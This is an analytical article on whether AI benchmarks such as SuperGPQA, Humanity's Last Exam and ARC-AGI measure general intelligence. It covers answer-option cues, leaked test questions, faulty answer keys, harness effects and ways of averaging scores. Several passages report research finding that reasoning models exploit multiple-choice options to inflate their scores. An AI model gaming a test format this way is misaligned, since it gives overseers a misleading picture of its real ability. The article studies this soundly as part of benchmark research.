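The same ratings show that many benchmarks test something different from what their makers intended. A civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also relies considerably on most of the other abilities, so a low score could have many causes. Several tests of reasoning about time contain almost nothing difficult. Most of the 20 benchmarks hardly test spatial reasoning or understanding other minds, so no analysis of those scores could have shown whether these two abilities belong to the general factor.

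For each of 14 benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues (the ADeLe Team) listed the abilities it claimed to measure and those it did measure, then calculated the share of all the listed abilities that were on both lists. MMLU-Pro scored 17%, or one ability out of six. The science test SciBench scored highest, at 40%, and nine benchmarks scored zero, including the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The standard is strict. Zhou and colleagues expect a test of an ability to include questions at a wide range of difficulty levels, so one made up entirely of moderately hard logic problems could fail as a test of logic.

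Demand ratings are much less helpful for niche fields, because a single scale for applied knowledge covers medicine, law, education, business, agriculture and most of engineering. A question about how wood shrinks and one about contract law could have identical ratings, even if a model had been trained on a thousand books about one subject and none about the other. The ratings would not reveal that difference, so testing a model's knowledge of wood still requires questions about wood.

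## What besides knowledge and reasoning goes into a score?

A model may correctly answer a question about wood without knowing much about wood, because cues in the options give the answer away or because it has seen the question before. It may also lose the point for a right answer because the answer key is mistaken. The first two problems mostly raise scores and the third mostly lowers them, so a total of 62% could overstate or understate the model's ability.

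### What the options give away

The options in a multiple-choice exam can help a test-taker find the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how much the options help a model that never sees the question. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. If an exam had no separate training questions, they trained the model on half of the exam and tested it on the other half.

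The table gives the results as percentages. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, and the last column applies the standard correction for guessing.

| Benchmark | Blind guessing | Options only | Options only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 | 46 |

SuperGPQA's ten options make blind guessing less likely to succeed, but they don't prevent a model from learning to pick the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. A model trained to do this did slightly better on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though it had more options to choose from. GPT-4 Turbo wrote MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that options written by language models, which SuperGPQA also contains, make this easier.

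The cues can be very simple. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a solver could do well by choosing the option least like the others. The new version has only two options per question, so that trick no longer works. After training, Qwen3-4B still got 83% on it without seeing the questions, while guessing would get 50%.

In the worst case, a model would use such cues on every SuperGPQA question it couldn't otherwise answer, and get 34% of those right. DeepSeek-R1's score of 61.82% would then mean that it could answer about 42% of the questions without cues or guessing, not the 57% we get by assuming it guessed blindly on the rest. The real effect is probably much smaller. Qwen3-4B had been trained on thousands of SuperGPQA's own options to recognize correct ones. Without such training, it got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can see the question may also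 not need the cues.

### Taking the options away

A more direct test removes the options and has the model write its own answer. Chandak and colleagues did this with 126 questions from GPQA Diamond that two people had judged specific enough to answer without options. A second model checked whether each answer matched the official one. Grades produced this way agreed with human grades about as well as the human graders agreed with one another.

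Scores fell by more than 20%, and the best model got 60%. The ranking changed too. Smaller commercial chat models such as GPT-4o mini tended to move up, while some open-weights models, including Meta's Llama 4 Scout, dropped sharply. Multiple choice therefore affects how models rank as well as how high they score.

Reasoning models may benefit most from seeing the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that large models did significantly better on multiple choice than in free text if they could reason after seeing the options. When models had to reason before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well they did without options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models given the full question often use the same strategies as models given only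 the options.

According to Chandak and colleagues, a model usually tries to solve a multiple-choice problem first, and if its result isn't among the options, it tries again or considers each option in turn. The options thus reveal mistakes that would go unnoticed in real work. This might account for some of the lead that reasoning models have on SuperGPQA's calculation questions, though nobody has measured how much.

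Multiple choice can also hide knowledge, even when it raises the overall score. In a small trial for *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), a test of spatial understanding in videos, GPT-5.4 scored 55.5% with options and 45.0% without them on the same 200 questions. But without options, it gave at least partly correct answers to 37% of the questions it got wrong with them.

Test makers can't simply delete the options from SuperGPQA. The question about plants kept in the dark, for example, makes no sense without its combinations of statements. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) screened 80,694 questions from six benchmarks, including SuperGPQA, and found only 38% suitable for rewriting in other formats. Chandak and colleagues found that questions that work without options are disproportionately scientific. A free-answer version of SuperGPQA would therefore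 lose some of the breadth that is its main attraction.

Humanity's Last Exam avoids most of the problem, since 76% of its questions require an exact answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that models scored higher on the other 24%, which are multiple-choice.

### Leaked questions

Contamination means that a model's training data contained the test's questions or answers. *SuperGPQA* reports that GPT-4o, o1-mini and a Gemini Flash model often reached the same wrong answers as exercise websites, by the same wrong steps, and concludes that there was "a significant risk of data leakage".

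Matching mistakes are good evidence of leakage, just as the same odd mistake in two pupils' homework suggests copying. Matching correct answers prove very little, because anyone who solves a problem properly will reach the same answer. Once experts had corrected the key, the memorised mistakes lowered the models' scores. Leaks raise scores when the website was right, and those leaks are much harder to notice.

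SuperGPQA is particularly exposed to contamination because its experts drew on published textbooks and websites, any of which could be in a model's training data. Translating a question and adding new answer options gives only limited protection. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), training on altered or approximate copies of test questions can help a model almost as much as training on clean material from the same field.

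If an exam is meant to measure graduate-level knowledge, a model that has seen the right textbook has a fair advantage, just as a student would. But a correct answer to a calculation question isn't necessarily evidence of reasoning, because a model that has memorized the solution may be unable to solve the same problem with different conditions.

The effect of a leak depends on how hard the exam is. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 9% of the questions. If it would have answered 60% of those correctly anyway, the leak adds 3.6 points to its total score. If it would have answered only 8% correctly, the leak adds 8.3 points and roughly doubles the score. Leaks can therefore distort scores much more easily on exams such as Humanity's Last Exam, where early models scored in single figures.

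### Detecting leaks

The simplest way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. But *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) notes that developers disclose little about their training data, even for models that anyone can download. Statistical methods can estimate from a model's behaviour whether it has seen a question, but they miss some leaked questions.

Outsiders have therefore devised indirect tests, and *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, the model has to pick out the original wording of a test question from among paraphrases. Another compares the date of the model's training data with the test's release date. Researchers can also write new questions in the style of an old test. Models did significantly worse on new questions modelled on the mathematics test GSM8K, and Bean and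 colleagues take this as a likely sign of contamination.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a stricter test. The researchers gave base models a problem from a benchmark and looked at what they wrote next. After solving problem 66 of HumanEval, a programming test, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced problems 67 to 70 in order. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer. By this standard, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9.1% of HumanEval and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base leaked 6.7%. These figures probably underestimate how much the models had memorised, because a model can remember an answer without being able to recite the whole question.

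### Keeping questions private

The usual remedy is to keep the questions or the answers secret. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis announced that 60% of its Intelligence Index now came from tests with private questions or held-out answers, the first time these had made up a majority. One of these tests is FrontierCode 2.0, a set of 132 programming tasks that its maker, Cognition, doesn't publish. Humanity's Last Exam has two private sets, the original and a second made from questions that arrived after the launch. Comparing a model's scores on public and private questions can reveal a leak.

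Keeping test questions secret depends on trust, however. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI created with funding from OpenAI. The two organisations kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and OpenAI's promise not to train on the questions was only verbal. Outsiders had no way to check whether it was kept, though this doesn't show that OpenAI broke it.

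Keeping test questions private doesn't stop a developer from training on very similar ones, or guarantee that customers get the model that was tested. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" because the team used different models for different benchmarks.

Keeping an answer key private also makes its mistakes harder to find, because only a few people can check it, instead of the thousands who could check a public one.

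### Wrong answer keys

Adversarial filtering keeps questions that models fail, so it also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 draft questions have wrong keys and that the filtering models solve 85% of the other 9,800. The models will usually fail the 200 faulty questions even when they answer correctly. The filter then leaves 1,470 sound questions and about 200 faulty ones, which raises the share of faulty questions from 2% to 12%.

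Human reviewers are supposed to catch these mistakes, but the reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam did not have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Solutions to graduate-level questions must have often taken longer than that to verify.

In 2025, FutureHouse, which develops AI for scientific research, used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. About 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions.

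The exam's makers responded in a later version of *Humanity's Last Exam*. They had recruited experts from leading American universities to audit 200 questions, removed or revised questions with similar faults, and then audited another 200. The experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of the second sample, with a margin of error of about five points. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate was about 18%. It rose to 25% when a single expert's dissent counted against a question, a rule the makers consider close to FutureHouse's approach.

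Much of the dispute is therefore about who decides whether an answer is correct. The makers argue that a single reviewer may not know about a decades-old paper that settles the question, which is a good reason to use several reviewers and let the question's author reply. They also point out that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to confirm from the literature. This is a weaker defence, because if other experts can't confirm an answer, they also can't confirm that a model was wrong to give a different one.

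A third argument is that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, a flaw SuperGPQA's inspectors tried to catch.

### A revised version of the exam

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. The Alibaba team had outside experts judge each question and answer, compared the official answers with several models' attempts, and left the final decision to its own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain.

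This doesn't mean that three-quarters of the exam is wrong. Some revisions changed only the explanation accompanying an answer, which doesn't affect scores. The team also attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so it left many questions in other subjects marked as uncertain because nobody could settle them with confidence.

One disputed question is about a method for speeding up language models, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The test-taker must say how often the draft is accepted when both models are the same. The original answer was below 100%, because calculations on real hardware differ slightly. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical rate. An engineer who had measured the rate might reasonably have preferred the original answer.

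The table shows scores on the questions without images, in percentages. "Changed questions" are those where the team altered the question or the answer.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
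| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 on the whole exam, which implies that the changed questions make up about a quarter of it. The other models' gains give similar figures. The faults had made every model look much further from a perfect score, but they had little effect on the ranking, which stayed the same apart from a tie.

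The gains may be somewhat inflated. A question was more likely to attract attention if models disagreed with its answer key, and models also suggested some of the repairs, so the revised key may favor answers that models give. Clarifying a question can also make it easier. Alibaba develops the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than its competitors.

The revision also weakens the evidence that models are badly overconfident. Testers ask each model how confident it is in its answer, and calibration error measures the gap between that confidence and the model's accuracy. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Apparently, some confident answers had been correct but were marked wrong because of errors in the original answer key.

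### How many points belong to the test?

Suppose 10% of an exam's keys are wrong. A model that always gives the true answer will lose those points and score 90%. More generally, if a model would answer a share *a* of the questions correctly and a share *e* of the keys are wrong, then

score ≈ *a* × (1 − *e*)

If 10% of SuperGPQA's answer keys were wrong, DeepSeek-R1's score of 61.82% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 69%, ignoring the few points a model might gain by choosing the same wrong answer that the key lists. Even a test-taker who answered every question correctly would have lost ten of the 38 points that DeepSeek-R1 lost.

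Correcting for wrong answer keys matters more as scores approach the ceiling. A perfect model would score about 85% on Humanity's Last Exam if all the disagreement in the makers' audit came from wrong keys, and 75% if a quarter of the keys were wrong. Claude Mythos Preview's 64.7% with tools would then be about 10 to 20 points below the best possible score, rather than 35. A score well above the ceiling would raise the suspicion that the model had seen the answer keys, since that is the easiest way to match the wrong ones.

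The audits don't show how many of SuperGPQA's keys are wrong, but there is some indirect evidence. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested gpt-oss, an open-weights model from OpenAI, 80 times on each of 3,600 SuperGPQA questions. Its average accuracy was 45%, but it was right every time on only 9% of the questions and at least once on 82%. On most questions it chose the official answer only some of the time, so the 45% is not the share of answers it reliably knew.

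On the remaining 18% of questions, the model never chose the official answer in 80 attempts. Blind guessing among ten options would hit the official answer at least once on practically every question, so the model must have consistently preferred other options. In some cases it was probably mistaken or repeating a wrong solution from a website, but in others the answer key may be wrong. Experts looking for errors in the key could start with these questions.

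### How carefully test makers work

Faults like these are easier to miss when a test's makers haven't said exactly what they want to measure. Bean and colleagues also reviewed how tests were designed, starting with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini narrowed them to 522. The 29 experts then selected 445 papers and answered 21 questions about each. When two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

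The review found that 78.2% of the papers defined what their benchmark measured. But 47.8% of those definitions concerned something contested, such as harmlessness, so about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted definition. About a third of the papers compared models with people, and 16.0% used statistical tests or reported the uncertainty in their results. In 27.0%, the makers chose at least some questions because they were easy to obtain. The review doesn't cover SuperGPQA or Humanity's Last Exam, which came out later.

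Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define what the test measures.
2. Measure that and nothing else.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Acknowledge the limits of any reused material.
5. Prepare for contamination, for example by holding some questions back.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Justify the claim that the test measures what it is supposed to.

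SuperGPQA's statement about AGI fails the first, since the paper never defines AGI. The second is harder to follow than it sounds, because most graduate-level questions require both facts and reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the facts separately and adjusting the scores. With the drying board, for instance, a tester could first ask at what moisture level wood starts to shrink. The tester would then count a wrong answer to the main problem as a failure of reasoning only if the model had known that level.

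## Why might a high score in every field fall short of general intelligence?

Suppose a future edition of SuperGPQA has no leaked questions, no cues in the options and no mistakes in its answer key, and a model scores 95% in all 285 subfields. Few people would doubt that the model has graduate-level knowledge, and under the sufficiency claim it would also be an AGI. Critics have three objections: developers can produce skill with enough training data, no list of fields covers everything, and good exam results have more than one possible explanation.

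### Skill that training data can buy

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills, so a skill is evidence of intelligence only relative to what went into it. Much simplified, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

The average covers tasks on which the system reaches a given level of skill. Generalising to a task is difficult when the task is very unlike anything the system has encountered. Prior knowledge is what the system starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning.

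Suppose two models both score 90% on a textile engineering exam, but one was trained on 1,000 books about textiles and the other on only two. Chollet's formula rates the second model much higher, because it had less experience and the questions were further from its training material.

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, because its quantities depend on the length of the shortest computer program that does a given job, and no general method can find that program. As a practical alternative, he designed puzzles that require very little prior knowledge, so that a high score can't come from reading widely.

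### How models do on Chollet's puzzles

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal moves, but isn't told what the cells represent or how to win. The score compares the number of actions the model needs on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A model that matches or beats the baseline on every level gets 100%.

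The leading models score close to the maximum on both newer versions. As of November 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in its *Results* at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 94.2% and 99.1%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8% and 97.7%.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and keeps its records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. The table shows scores as percentages. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize, and those for two other models come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

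| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%.

The 99.9% that OpenAI advertised for GPT-6 Astra therefore came from the more generous set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in about two months. TNW also notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

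It isn't obvious which harness is fairer. A person playing the game remembers their reasoning from earlier moves, so a model that loses its own has a handicap that people don't. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes this case for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the standard harness treats every company's models alike. With either harness, the score measures the model and its software together.

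Some harnesses also contain human ideas about how to solve the puzzles. Zeng and colleagues built one that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. In July 2026, this harness raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on the public games to 99% without any change to the models. Some of that skill came from the researchers, and Chollet wants to subtract this kind of preparation. OpenAI's two settings are much less open to this criticism because they contain no advice about games.

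### Have models passed Chollet's test?

By the foundation's measure, the best models now learn unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people do. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Critics can therefore no longer cite low ARC scores as evidence that language models can't acquire new skills.

But ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a model takes during a game, not the games, puzzles and programs in its training data, which also belong in the denominator of Chollet's formula. A developer could raise a model's score by training it on 100,000 similar games, and readers couldn't tell from the score that this had happened.

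ARC scores also can't establish the sufficiency claim, because a system can do well on the puzzles and be capable of little else. According to Faisal, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on a public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. The model is less than a thousandth the size of BLOOM and would almost certainly do very badly at law. Yi-Chia Chen won the foundation's 2026 ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25%; the winning score the year before was 24.03%. These results show how quickly people can build systems that are good at one class of puzzle. The foundation is now developing ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

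### Does it matter how a system got its skill?

The main reply to Chollet is that a system's abilities matter more than how it acquired them. A patient choosing a surgeon wants to know how past operations went, not how long the surgeon took to learn. If a model is as good as a specialist in every field, it seems odd to refuse to call it general because its developers put a lot of work into it.

Dhar and colleagues, who take this side, compared models' results on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Models with higher ARC scores didn't reliably get higher ratings. ARC scores also didn't track results on three practical tests, including one of extracting names and other items from text.

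This reply works well when the test covers the tasks that people care about, but less well when the test stands in for something else, because what we can infer from a score then depends on how the model prepared. Suppose two models score 95% in wood science, one after studying textbooks and the other after practising on 100,000 exam-style questions. If a builder asked both why a particular floor had buckled, we'd have more reason to trust the first. So even somebody who cares only about results needs to know how a model got its score, unless they have already tested it on the tasks they care about.

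### No exam samples everything

According to Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that broad claims about benchmarks routinely go beyond the particular tasks that make them up. They were disputing the kind of reasoning a defender of the exam could offer, that 285 subfields leave very little to infer.

A poll of 1,000 voters can describe an electorate of 50 million because the pollster can define the electorate and give each voter a known chance of selection. SuperGPQA's 26,529 questions can't describe general ability in the same way, because nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks from which to draw at random. The benchmark's subfields include three kinds of traditional Chinese medicine but not English literature. A different group of people would have chosen different subfields, but their test would also have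 left out everything that doesn't fit into a multiple-choice question.

We can rely on exams and job interviews only because we know a great deal about people in advance. This weakens another reply to the objection, which is that it proves too much because no finite set of tests could show that a person is generally intelligent either. A driving examiner can pass a learner after 40 minutes because long experience shows that people who drive well for that long will usually drive well the next day, and won't lose basic knowledge such as what a bicycle is. Researchers have much less experience with language models, and what they learned from one generation may not hold for the next.

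Finite tests still have value despite this objection. A score of 95% in every subfield would be good evidence of how a model would do on further questions of the same kind, written by similar people from similar books. But it can't support a claim about all tasks unless someone gives a reason to think the remaining tasks resemble the ones on the exam.

### Two explanations that fit every score

Reynolds makes the problem more precise with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, so we expect the next one to be green. We can call an emerald "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2031, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they make conflicting predictions about any emerald first examined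 in 2031. Examining more emeralds before then won't help us choose between them.

A high score in every field could mean that the model has general ability, or only that it is good at short, fixed questions of a familiar kind. The table shows what we would expect to see under each explanation.

| Next test | General ability | Ability at short, familiar, fixed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice in a 286th subfield | Success | Success |
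| A new edition of the same exam | Success | Success |
| A game with no stated rules or goal | Success | Probable failure |
| A month-long project with changing instructions | Success | Probable failure |

Probability theory shows why testing more fields doesn't help us tell whether a model has general ability. Each new result multiplies the odds of general ability by the probability of that result if the model has it, divided by the probability if it doesn't. Suppose the odds start even and the model has a 95% chance of passing the exam in any new subfield either way. Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95, or 1, so they are still even after 285 passes. Now suppose the model would have a 90% chance of passing the game test with general ability, but only a 30% chance without it. A single pass would then triple the odds.

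Adding fields to a benchmark can rule out the possibility that a model is good at only a few subjects. If a model has passed only physics and chemistry, for example, it may be good only at science, and a pass in history counts against that explanation. But adding fields can't rule out the possibility that the model does well only in the format the exams share. Reynolds lists several other conditions that a battery of tests may hold constant, such as the absence of tools and of other people to deal with.

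### Is the rival explanation far-fetched?

A defender of exams might say that nobody seriously believes a model is brilliant only at exams, just as nobody seriously believes that emeralds are grue. Goodman's own solution was to prefer terms with a history of successful predictions, and "green" has a much better record than "grue".

By that standard, the narrow explanation has a better record than grue. By late July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but it scored below 8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI writes that the low scores puzzled its staff, who presumably expected a model that good at mathematics to handle simple puzzle games. A narrow explanation would have predicted the result better, although the harness was responsible for part of the low score.

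Results since then have favoured general ability. GPT-6 Astra's success at the games is evidence that it can handle more than fixed questions with stated goals. A few dozen unfamiliar games can therefore add more to the case for generality than another hundred academic subjects. But the games are short, have definite solutions and don't involve other people, so success at them doesn't count against other alternatives to general ability.

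Reynolds also accepts that strong correlations between fields are better evidence than the number of fields. But the scores all come from exams, so their correlations can't show what happens when the format changes.

### Two good results that don't add up

Someone might try to infer general intelligence from exam scores in stages, first showing that the scores reflect knowledge and then that knowledge is useful at work. Reynolds argues that the overall inference might not be well supported even if each step is.

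One of his examples is about legal research. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. The reviewed drafts may still be unreliable, because the tool may miss an important case, leaving no invented citation for a lawyer to catch. If this happens in 20% of drafts, one in five final memos will be defective even though both findings are true. The first study didn't test searching and the second counted only invented citations, so neither measured this failure.

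Something similar has happened in practice. Reynolds reports that companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. In a study published in 2025, Magesh and colleagues tested two leading tools and found that they hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

A chain can fail even if both studies use the same systems and cases. In the made-up figures below, two systems each write 100 drafts, and lawyers review them all.

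| System | Defective drafts | Defects caught | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher exam score | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Lower exam score | 40 | 39 | 1 |

A system with higher exam scores could write fewer defective drafts yet leave more defects after lawyers review them, because its mistakes are harder to spot. For example, lawyers might catch 6 of the better system's 10 defects and 39 of the worse system's 40, leaving four from the better system and one from the worse. One study could accurately report that the better system writes fewer defective drafts, and another that lawyers catch 90% of defects (45 out of 50). Applying that 90% rate to each system would wrongly predict one remaining defect from the better system and four from the worse.

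Reynolds recommends checking whether five things stay the same at each step from evidence to conclusion: the system, the cases, the working conditions, the outcome and the period. At least the cases, the conditions and the outcome change between a SuperGPQA score and a claim about general intelligence. The claim could still be true, and a chain of studies could support it if each study started where the last one finished, but Reynolds argues that every step must be justified.

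### Abilities that exams leave out

Even if exam scores measured knowledge perfectly, they would miss much of what people mean by intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues tested ten equally weighted abilities with tasks adapted from those psychologists use on people. The table shows the percentage of available points that GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) earned on each ability.

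| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| AGI Score | 27 | 57 |

The first four abilities are the closest to what written exams test. GPT-5 got 90% of the points for those and 35% for the other six. A written exam would have made GPT-5 look close to general intelligence, even though most of the remaining work was in abilities the exam didn't measure.

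The most striking result is the zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. A model with this ability could remember the gist of a story or keep following a user's correction without a reminder. A closed-book exam can't detect that this ability is missing, because everything a model needs for the exam was already in its training data.

These profiles describe older models, and later ones are far more capable. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that software around a model can make up for some memory weaknesses, since preserving earlier reasoning added 37 points to GPT-6 Astra's score. But remembering the last hundred moves of a game is much easier than remembering what a colleague explained months ago.

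Tests designed for people may also fail to measure the same abilities in machines. Reynolds cites a 2026 experiment by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models psychological questionnaires about attitudes such as sexism and racism. The answers correlated with one another much as theories of human psychology predict. But ranking the models by their answers didn't give the same order as ranking them by their behavior in related tasks, and models whose answers were more sexist or racist tended to behave less so. The experiment tested attitudes rather than cognitive abilities, so it doesn't refute the AGI Score, but it does show that a questionnaire that works on people may not work on models.

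### How an average can hide a zero

The AGI Score is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability can offset weakness in another. A system with nine abilities at 100 and one at 0 scores 90. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system that lacks memory or the ability to reason shouldn't count as nearly general.

One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The same system scores 0 on this measure because one of its scores is zero. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and inverts the result, is stricter still for scores above zero. The table shows the effect when nine abilities are at 100.

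| Tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 63 | 9 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 91 |

All three belong to a family with an adjustable exponent *p*:

mean = ((*s*₁<sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*ₙ<sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* = 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as *p* gets close to 0. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

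Those numbers depend on the value substituted for a zero score. A single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one ten-thousandth would give about 25% for the same model. The measure is also extremely sensitive to small gains in the weakest ability. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30, its arithmetic mean would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

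GPT-5 scores 24% on the new measure, and versions of the model scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2. Fourati supports the measure by noting that 24% is closer to those scores than GPT-5's ordinary average is. This is weak evidence, because a strict average will usually be closer to a hard test's scores even if the two are unrelated.

A more basic objection is that some zero scores don't matter much. A person blind from birth would do very badly in visual processing, and a strict geometric mean would put their total near zero, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. According to Reynolds, whether a strength can offset a weakness depends on the purpose. A lawyer's skill at arithmetic can't make up for inventing a citation, but it might well make up for slow reading.

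Using a different kind of average would hardly change a model's overall SuperGPQA score. DeepSeek-R1's scores in the 13 disciplines have an arithmetic mean of 60.0% and a geometric mean of 59.8%, because none of them is especially low. The average therefore hides little about the disciplines on the exam, but no averaging formula can account for abilities the exam doesn't test.

### Simple tasks, every time

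Models usually answer each exam question only once, so their scores are also weak evidence of consistency. Humanity's First Exam, from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, tests consistency with easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues grouped their 544 prompts into families of four closely related tasks and tested 18 models. One task is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

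The top five models, which got 96% to 98% right on a single try, could solve every family with four tries. When they had to be right on every repeat and variant, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual results between 80.5% and 92.4%. The least reliable of the 18 models lost 80 points under the stricter rule.

Much of the drop for the best models comes from occasional errors adding up over several questions. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The lower figure reflects the same occasional mistakes rather than a further weakness, and it shows how much they matter to someone who needs a long series of correct answers.

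A single total can also hide inconsistency in ordinary benchmarks. Reynolds describes an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. In a typical comparison, scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points, but the average score changed by less than one percentage point because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others.

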